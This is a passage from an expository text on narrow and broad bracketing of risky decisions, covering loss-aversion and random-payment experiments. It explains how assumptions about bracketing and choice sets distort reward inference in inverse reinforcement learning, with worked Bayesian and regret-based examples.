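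The evaluation period also doesn't always reflect how an investor feels about losses. Pension funds can invest for decades, but Benartzi and Thaler note that their managers must report results regularly and don't expect to keep their jobs that long. Universities often tie spending to the recent value of their endowments, so a few bad years can force them to cut programmes. A learner who treated these institutions' portfolios as evidence of personal loss aversion would partly be measuring the effects of reporting and budget rules.

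### Changing the evaluation period

An experimenter can avoid some of this ambiguity by controlling when people see their results. In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) had some participants decide how much to invest in a risky asset one round at a time and showed them the return after each round. Others had to choose their investments for three rounds in advance. According to Ellis and Freeman, people invested less when they made decisions and saw returns round by round.

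Myopic loss aversion predicts a difference in this direction. In Samuelson's bet, the highest λ at which a person would accept rises from 2 to 5 when they evaluate three plays together. If random assignment makes the groups similar, a difference in their investments can't come from a difference in λ. But the groups differed both in how often they saw returns and in how often they could change their investments, so this comparison alone doesn't show which mattered.

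In most later experiments of this kind, people who received less frequent feedback invested between 30% and 80% more. The effect may also extend to professional investors. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, an online summary by researchers of their own work, reports a natural field experiment in which professional traders showed it. This is evidence against the idea that experience always removes the effect, but it doesn't establish how often traders evaluate their results when nobody controls the feedback.

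Beshears and colleagues (2017), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, did not reproduce the effect when they used longer delays and more realistic investments. They traced the difference to the earlier experiments' gamble, in which a losing investor loses the whole amount invested. Their result casts doubt on using laboratory estimates to explain ordinary portfolios.

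An experiment may fail to find the effect because participants are not loss averse enough for the longer period to matter, or because they are so loss averse that they avoid the asset either way. The experimenter also can't control which returns participants add together, so they may ignore the reporting schedule and, for example, keep a running total in their heads.

### Paying for one decision at random

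Many experimenters ask participants for dozens of choices but pay for only one, drawn at random. This saves money and prevents winnings from accumulating. It also gives an expected-utility maximiser no reason to combine the decisions, even when considering them all at once.

1. Suppose there are N decisions and the experimenter pays for each with probability 1/N. A person who picks a₁, a₂ and so on will receive one of these outcomes, never their sum.
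2. If w is the outside money that the person counts, the expected utility of the whole plan is (1/N)(E[u(w + a₁)] + E[u(w + a₂)] + … + E[u(w + a_N)]).
3. Each choice appears in only one term, so changing a₁ has no effect on the value of the others.
4. The best plan is therefore the best option in each decision, which is exactly what a narrow bracketer with the same u and w picks.

In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, B and C dominates A and D when both decisions count. If a coin toss instead determines which decision counts, A and D gives a 62.5% chance of avoiding a loss, compared with 50% for B and C. A person who prefers more money to less can then reasonably choose either pair, so choosing A and D is no longer a sign of narrow bracketing.

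Outside wealth remains in every term of the formula, so random payment doesn't prevent researchers from estimating ω. Andersen and colleagues paid for at most one of the 60 lottery choices. Their data can show whether people count their savings, but under expected utility they can't show whether people would combine two lotteries.

Paying a random selection of people has a different effect from paying for a random decision. If one participant in ten receives the total from all their choices, participants still have a reason to combine their choices because u applies to that total.

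### When the argument fails

The second step relies on expected utility. Someone who weights probabilities non-linearly may value a lottery differently once it becomes part of a larger one.

For example, suppose someone ignores outside wealth and has the utility curvature and probability weights that Andersen and colleagues estimated when they allowed for probability weighting. This person can have a sure 600 kroner or an 80% chance of 1,000. They treat the 80% chance as about 73%, which together with the curvature makes the gamble worth about 543 kroner to them, so they take the sure amount.

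Now suppose a coin toss determines whether this decision counts, and the person gets nothing if it doesn't. If they work out the overall odds, the choice is between a 50% chance of 600 kroner and a 40% chance of 1,000. They treat these chances as about 44% and 35%. The 40% chance of 1,000 is then as good to them as a 50% chance of about 658 kroner, so the payment rule makes them switch to the gamble even though their preferences haven't changed.

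This doesn't happen if the person evaluates each decision as though it were certain to count, which economists call isolation. Andersen and colleagues note that fitting a probability-weighting model to randomly paid choices requires this assumption. Formally, this is the compound independence axiom, under which a person's preference between two lotteries stays the same when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third lottery. An analyst who fits prospect theory to such data one decision at a time therefore assumes a form of narrow bracketing.

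The evidence mostly supports isolation. Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Does the Random-Lottery Incentive System Elicit True Preferences?*, found that participants did not behave as if they had combined the whole experiment into one lottery. Most studies that compare paying for some decisions with paying for all of them have found no difference in choices. This is consistent with narrow bracketing, because a broad bracketer would often choose differently when all the payoffs add up. It does not prove narrow bracketing, because the difference would be small for a broad bracketer whose utility is nearly linear over the stakes.

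The way choices are presented can make people less likely to evaluate each one separately. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy (2018) compared people who made a single choice with people who made a list of choices and were paid for one at random. The random payment changed people's choices when the list appeared in order on one screen, but there was no significant difference when each choice appeared on its own screen, in random order. This matters for measures like Holt and Laury's, which usually show all ten choices together.

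Experiments on bracketing avoid the problem by paying for every part of a decision. Rabin and Weizsäcker told participants that the gains and losses from both choices would be added to their payment. Ellis and Freeman drew at random between whole decisions, so people had a reason to combine the parts of a decision but not separate decisions. They assume in their analysis that people don't connect one decision with another.

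### What a data set must record

To infer a bracket, a learner needs to know what else the person faced when they chose, including other open decisions, income, savings, and existing risks and how those risks related to the choice. A record of wealth doesn't establish that the person counted it, as the Danish results show. But without one, an analyst who assumes that people count some fixed share of their wealth can't estimate that share.

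Researchers need to know when a person saw each result and when they could change their choice. An investor who receives monthly statements but can trade only once a year is in a different position from one who can trade every month. Even with complete dates, researchers can't determine the evaluation period, because people can ignore a statement or remember an earlier loss. Data on when people checked their accounts would help, especially if the reporting schedule changed while their investment options stayed the same.

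The data also need to show whether the payoffs were added or one was drawn, the probability of payment, and whether people kept earlier winnings. Holt and Laury, for instance, required participants to give up their earnings from the small-stakes list before starting the large-stakes one, so that those earnings wouldn't add to their wealth. The data should also identify hypothetical payoffs, the order of the decisions, and which decisions appeared together. If the data omit the payment rule, a learner may misclassify an expected-utility maximiser's best response to random payment as narrow bracketing.

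## Adding the bracket to reward inference

Learning a reward function raises the same problem as measuring risk aversion in economics, often with less information about what else the person was deciding. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to estimate its reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen. Preference learning uses more direct evidence, such as which of two outcomes a person picks. Both need a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with a given reward function would act.

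*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common models. In the optimality model, people always take the best action. The Boltzmann-rational model is the logit formula from the opening section, with choice precision φ. In the maximal causal entropy model, people pursue reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied.

None of these models has an explicit bracket, but anyone who applies them to risky choices has to pick one. The models usually divide a task into steps and value a plan by the expected sum of its rewards. If the reward at each step is a curved function u of the money won at that step, two gambles are worth E[u(x₁)] + E[u(x₂)], which is the narrow formula. To describe a broad bracketer, the programmer has to keep a running total w and make the reward for winning x equal to u(w + x) − u(w). Without discounting, these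 differences add up to the change in the utility of the total. A programmer who leaves out the running total has therefore assumed narrow bracketing, perhaps without noticing.

### A joint posterior over preference and bracket

The alternative is to treat the bracket as a hidden variable. Let θ stand for the person's preference and b for the bracket. The learner starts with a prior probability for every combination of the two. After seeing the person make choice c from an offer, it updates them all:

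P(θ, b | c) ∝ P(c | θ, b, offer) × P(θ, b).

The sign ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to sum to one. These probabilities become the prior for the next choice. Summing them over b gives the probability of each preference, taking into account the uncertainty about the bracket.

Suppose a person is either a narrow or a broad bracketer and has a loss-aversion coefficient λ of either 1.5 or 2.5, with all four types equally likely. Each type gives the answer that fits its preference and bracket 90% of the time. The person first accepts two plays of Samuelson's $200/$100 bet, offered as an all-or-nothing pair, and then refuses a single play.

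| Type | Fitting answer to the pair | Fitting answer to one play | Probability after the pair | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, λ = 1.5 | Accept | Accept | 0.32 | 0.083 |
| Narrow, λ = 2.5 | Refuse | Refuse | 0.04 | 0.083 |
| Broad, λ = 1.5 | Accept | Accept | 0.32 | 0.083 |
| Broad, λ = 2.5 | Accept | Refuse | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Only a broad bracketer with λ = 2.5 would give both answers without making an error. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for that type and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each of the other three, so that type's posterior probability is 0.81/1.08 = 0.75.

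A learner that assumes narrow bracketing does much worse than the joint learner. After the person accepts the pair, the narrow learner gives λ = 1.5 a probability of 0.9. The refusal then returns that probability to its starting value of 0.5, because under narrow bracketing the two answers contradict each other and either could be the mistake. The joint learner gives λ = 2.5 a probability of 0.83.

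The prior still matters. If the learner starts with Rabin and Weizsäcker's estimate that 11% of people bracket broadly, the same two answers raise the probability of the broad type with λ = 2.5 to only 0.34. If the person gives both answers again and the errors are independent, the probability rises to 0.825.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that can choose its questions should ask ones that broad and narrow bracketers would answer differently. If the possible loss stays at $100 a play and the prize is G, the limits worked out earlier for one play and for two combined plays imply that a broad bracketer accepts the pair when G is above $50 × (λ + 1), and a narrow bracketer accepts it when G is above $100 × λ. Their answers therefore differ when the prize is between $175 and $250 if λ = 2.5, and between $125 and $150 if λ = 1.5. No prize falls in both ranges, so the learner should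 choose one between $175 and $250, because it now assigns most of its probability to λ = 2.5.

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give a rule that can be used to choose a question from this range. For any two candidate descriptions of a person, they find the best action under each and calculate its regret under the other, which is how much worse it is than the best action under that other description. They then choose the question for which the product of the two regrets is largest. The product is large only if the two descriptions have different best actions and those actions differ clearly in value under both.

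With λ = 2.5, a broad bracketer's regret from refusing the pair is G − 175, and a narrow bracketer's regret from accepting it is 250 − G. The rule therefore gives G = $212.50, where the product of the two regrets is largest and each is $37.50. Under a logit model with φ = 0.04, a broad bracketer accepts this offer 82% of the time and a narrow bracketer 18% of the time.

This question doesn't rule out a narrow bracketer with λ = 1.5, who would also accept. A hedge distinguishes broad from narrow bracketers more clearly. In the earlier example, two opposite bets on one coin toss each win $110 or lose $100. Together they guarantee $10, so a broad bracketer accepts the pair whatever λ is, while a narrow bracketer refuses if λ is above 1.1. In the four-type example, the probability of broad bracketing is 0.83 after the first two answers. It rises to 0.98 if the person accepts the hedge and falls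 to 0.36 if they refuse. However, the example leaves out correlation neglect, which could also explain a refusal.

The hedge also shows that a biased person can reveal more than an unbiased one, provided the learner knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives another example, in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, while an optimistic one risks the hole to head for the larger reward, revealing where that reward is. With the hedge, a broad bracketer's acceptance reveals nothing about λ, but a known narrow bracketer's answer reveals whether λ is above or below 1.1.

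Cheng and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with 36 candidate risk attitudes and 500 possible questions. Asking random questions eventually identified the right candidate but took up to 5,000 rounds. Asking questions chosen by the rule was much faster. The researchers also tried a version that averages the product of regrets over many pairs of candidates, weighted by the candidates' current probabilities. This helps at the start, when the true candidate may not be one of the two most probable.

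They were thinking of automated financial advisers, which can ask a client only a limited number of questions. Their candidates differ in how they value outcomes, weigh risk and, in some simulations, discount the future, but all bracket choices the same way. When the true risk attitude was missing from the list, the version that averages over pairs eventually converged on the closest candidate, while asking random questions didn't lead to convergence at all. Faster convergence therefore doesn't protect against a wrong bracket. If every candidate brackets narrowly and the client doesn't, good questions may only make the learner converge on the wrong risk attitude sooner.

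### Options the person did not consider

Ellis and Freeman remark in a footnote that a narrow bracketer acts as if she perceives each alternative correctly but misperceives the budget set, the set of outcomes she can reach. A learner that models her as comparing all four combinations in Tversky and Kahneman's problem therefore uses the wrong set of options.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

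They measured the damage in four simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route among those she was considering. The robot assumed she was considering a different set of routes, and used the logit formula to infer how much she cared about avoiding lava and about route length. Regret is how much worse the robot's next route was, by the person's true reward, than if it had assumed the correct set. Each row averages 24 randomly generated cases.

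| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of hers and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of hers and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All of hers and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some of hers and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes and the robot leaves the rejected route out of the set it compares her choice against. If every other route in that set is better than the one she chose, she seems to have picked the worst one, and the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. In one case, it inferred that she liked both lava and long routes.

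The error has equal and opposite effects in the first two rows. When the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping her set with the robot's reverses the effect of the error. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

These sets were random rather than based on observed human habits. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which ruled out the one route that avoided the lava. This small misunderstanding about which routes the person considered produced a regret of 0.666.

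Assuming the wrong bracket can also reverse an inference. Suppose a learner sees the choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students, assumes broad bracketing and allows that people might dislike money. As noted in the opening section, under that assumption no increasing utility function can explain why A and D was so much more popular than B and C, but a decreasing one can. The learner would therefore find that a preference for less money fits the students' answers better than a preference for more.

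Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely, and checking unlikely combinations with the person. Checking with the person also works well for bracketing, but assuming a large set could make the inference worse. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, the larger set consists of all four combinations, and assuming that the students compared them produces the reversed inference.

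A bracket determines both which options a person considers and what each choice means. In Freedman and colleagues' framework, a grounding function maps each choice to its result. A narrow bracketer takes picking A to mean gaining $240, while a broad bracketer takes it to mean gaining $240 plus the result of the other decision. A learner therefore needs to allow for different meanings of the same choice as well as different sets of options. The joint posterior does this by using a separate likelihood for each bracket.

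### How much error a behavioural model can tolerate

The students' case raises a more general question about how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate answer it for a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes one behavioural model, but a different model produces the behaviour, and the learner picks a reward function that makes the assumed model match the behaviour it observes. Skalse and Abate ask when this reward function is guaranteed to have the same best plans as the true one, and when it is guaranteed to rank all plans in the same order.

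A learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model identifies the best plans correctly exactly when the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. It gets the full ranking right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different φ. Under the causal entropy model, the learner can be wrong only about the weight on varied behaviour and still get the full ranking right. The optimality model allows no error. Under all three models, the learner may get even the best plans wrong if it has the wrong discount rate or is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

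Narrow bracketing breaks the condition for the best plans whenever people's most common combination of choices doesn't have the best total, as with A and D. The condition still holds for CARA preferences and independent gambles, where both brackets have the same best choice. The learner can tolerate a wrong φ when it can rescale the whole reward function to compensate. It can't do this if it has fixed the value of a dollar gained at one, as in most of the examples so far. For example, someone with λ = 2.5 and φ = 0.04 refuses Samuelson's single bet 73% of the time, and a learner that assumes φ = 0.02 will fit that frequency with λ = 3.

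A nearly right ranking might be good enough, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. The results are hardly more encouraging. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learner about 0.5 away from the truth for some reward functions, which means that the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to outcomes. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a small error when the observed behaviour is slightly off.

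These are worst cases, and they are severe partly because the distance ignores how strong a preference is. Two people who accept a bet 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but they rank the two options in opposite orders. Mistaking one for the other would do little harm to either. The results also allow for a very wide range of reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the range could remove some of the worst errors. Describing risk preferences by γ and λ alone narrows it, but this helps only if the person's real preferences are close to that form.

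### Separating preferences from biases

Since any fixed behavioural model will be somewhat wrong, it's tempting to let the learner discover the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't provide it. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three extreme explanations fit everything that a person could do:

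- The person wants nothing and simply follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these actions.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they did.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they did, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't help here, because the extreme explanations are about as simple as any that fit, while a realistic account of human biases is complicated. A realistic account also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. An algorithm therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't deduce from observation.

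The four-type example already makes such an assumption, that people usually choose the option they prefer. Without it, the learner would also have to consider a mirror image of each type, which has the opposite preferences and picks the option it likes less 90% of the time. Each mirror image predicts the same answers as the original. If the learner starts with all eight types equally likely, the 0.75 probability on the broad type with λ = 2.5 is split equally between that type and its mirror image, at 0.375 each, and the learner can't tell them apart by asking more questions.

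In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with only a few added assumptions. They simulated agents with several biases, including short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. In every version, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that the learner was given the agent's rewards for some tasks.

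Learning the planner could give better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners need a middle ground between flexible methods and what researchers already know about human biases. The network was the main weakness, so with a better one the gain might exceed the loss.

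Bracketing is a good candidate for that middle ground, because the learner only has to consider a few possible brackets and can write down an exact formula for each. Four assumptions would help it to separate the bracket from the preference:

- People prefer more money to less. This rules out the mirror images and makes dominated combinations informative.
- Showing the totals doesn't change a person's utility function, so the learner can estimate it from answers to combined gambles.
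- A person brackets similar decisions in the same way. This is a version of the assumption about planning that Shah and colleagues made.
- The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment worked like this.

The last two assumptions are needed together, because a bracket measured where the learner knows the reward is useful only if it carries over to other decisions. Evidence that it does is limited, since broad bracketing was much more common in the shopping experiment than in the risk experiment. A learner could use the shopping result as a prior for similar purchases, but would need new evidence before applying it to investments.

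### What risk-sensitive methods treat as one outcome

Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning already allow for attitudes to risk. They differ in what they treat as a single outcome, and that choice works as a bracket.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses a value function like the one in prospect theory. The simulated person estimates how good each action is and, after each step, compares that estimate with the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. The value function applies to the difference, so a gain or loss means that one step turned out better or worse than estimated. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrate the method on a simple grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes, which they built with a company's data on prices and travel times.

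In this model, the value z of an action settles where

E[v(Y − z)] = v₀,

where v is the value function, Y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and v₀ is a fixed acceptance level. Take v₀ = 0 and let v be linear except for λ = 2.5. One play of Samuelson's bet is then worth about −$14.29, because 200 + 14.29 is 2.5 times 100 − 14.29. Adding a sure amount to Y raises z by the same amount, so two plays in succession, without discounting, are worth exactly twice as much, −$28.57. The sign depends only on whether λ is above 2. No value of λ can describe someone who refuses one play and accepts two, like the person in the four-type example. If the programmer instead treats both plays as one step with a combined payoff, the same person accepts them. The bracket therefore depends on how the programmer divides the task into steps.

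Cheng and colleagues describe risk aversion as a weighted mix of the average loss and the average of the worst losses. In their one-period version, each question concerns a single random loss, and the learner assumes the person judges it alone. Their longer-horizon version works backwards, replacing the risk at each step with a sure amount before evaluating the previous step. Two independent losses again count separately if they occur at successive steps, but together if they occur in one question.

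*Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) used data from 23 students in Beijing who were asked to inflate 30 virtual balloons. Each pump earned 10 points but could burst the balloon, in which case the student lost all the points from that balloon. The bursting point was equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 128 pumps, so someone who knew this and wanted the highest average score would have stopped at about 64. The students averaged 29 pumps.

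Here the unit of decision is a single pump. The inferred reward depends on how many pumps the person has made and on whether earlier balloons burst or were cashed in at the same point. The half of the students who pumped less seemed to rely more on what happened to the previous balloon. They may have been learning about the odds, which they hadn't been told, or adding a recent loss to the current decision, like Tversky and Kahneman's bettor at the races. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because it records where earlier balloons ended but not the running total of points.

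All three methods thus set the bracket in advance. The economic methods described earlier, including Zheng and Zhou's from 2025, estimate the bracket, but they do so from answers already collected to a fixed list of questions. To combine the two approaches, a method like Cheng and colleagues' would need to add brackets to its list of candidates and include both separate and combined offers among its possible questions.

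### Predicting a person and acting for them

A learner that has identified the bracket must still choose which formula to use when deciding on someone's behalf. Suppose it has established with certainty that a person is a narrow bracketer with λ = 2.5, and it must accept or refuse two plays of Samuelson's bet for them. The narrow formula values the pair at −50 and correctly predicts that the person would refuse, but the broad formula values the pair at +25. Skalse and Abate draw a related distinction between using an inferred reward to imitate someone, which only requires the reward to reproduce their behaviour, and using it to find out what they really want.

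One position is that the learner should accept the bets, because narrow bracketing is a mistake about how to reach a goal, not part of the goal itself. Ellis and Freeman found few people between the narrow and broad extremes, which they take to suggest that narrow bracketing is a heuristic rather than a preference. People may not know how to combine decisions, may not realise how much they could gain by doing so, or may want to keep things simple. Ellis and Freeman did not try to separate these explanations, but under any of them, a person might welcome an adviser that combines the decisions for them. The strongest evidence for this position is that when Tversky and Kahneman showed people only the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

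The other position is that the separate results matter to the person. If a loss on one bet will hurt even when the other bet wins, as in the regret explanation of narrow framing, the −50 measures a real effect that an adviser looking only at the total ignores. Taken literally, though, this position also means the adviser should choose A and D for someone who feels each result separately, even though doing so is certain to cost them $10. That seems hard to defend if the person will only ever see the total, but easier if they will experience each gain and loss.

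More choices of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because both positions predict the same behaviour. Choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. The learner could show the person the totals and ask again, but someone would still have to decide which answer should count.
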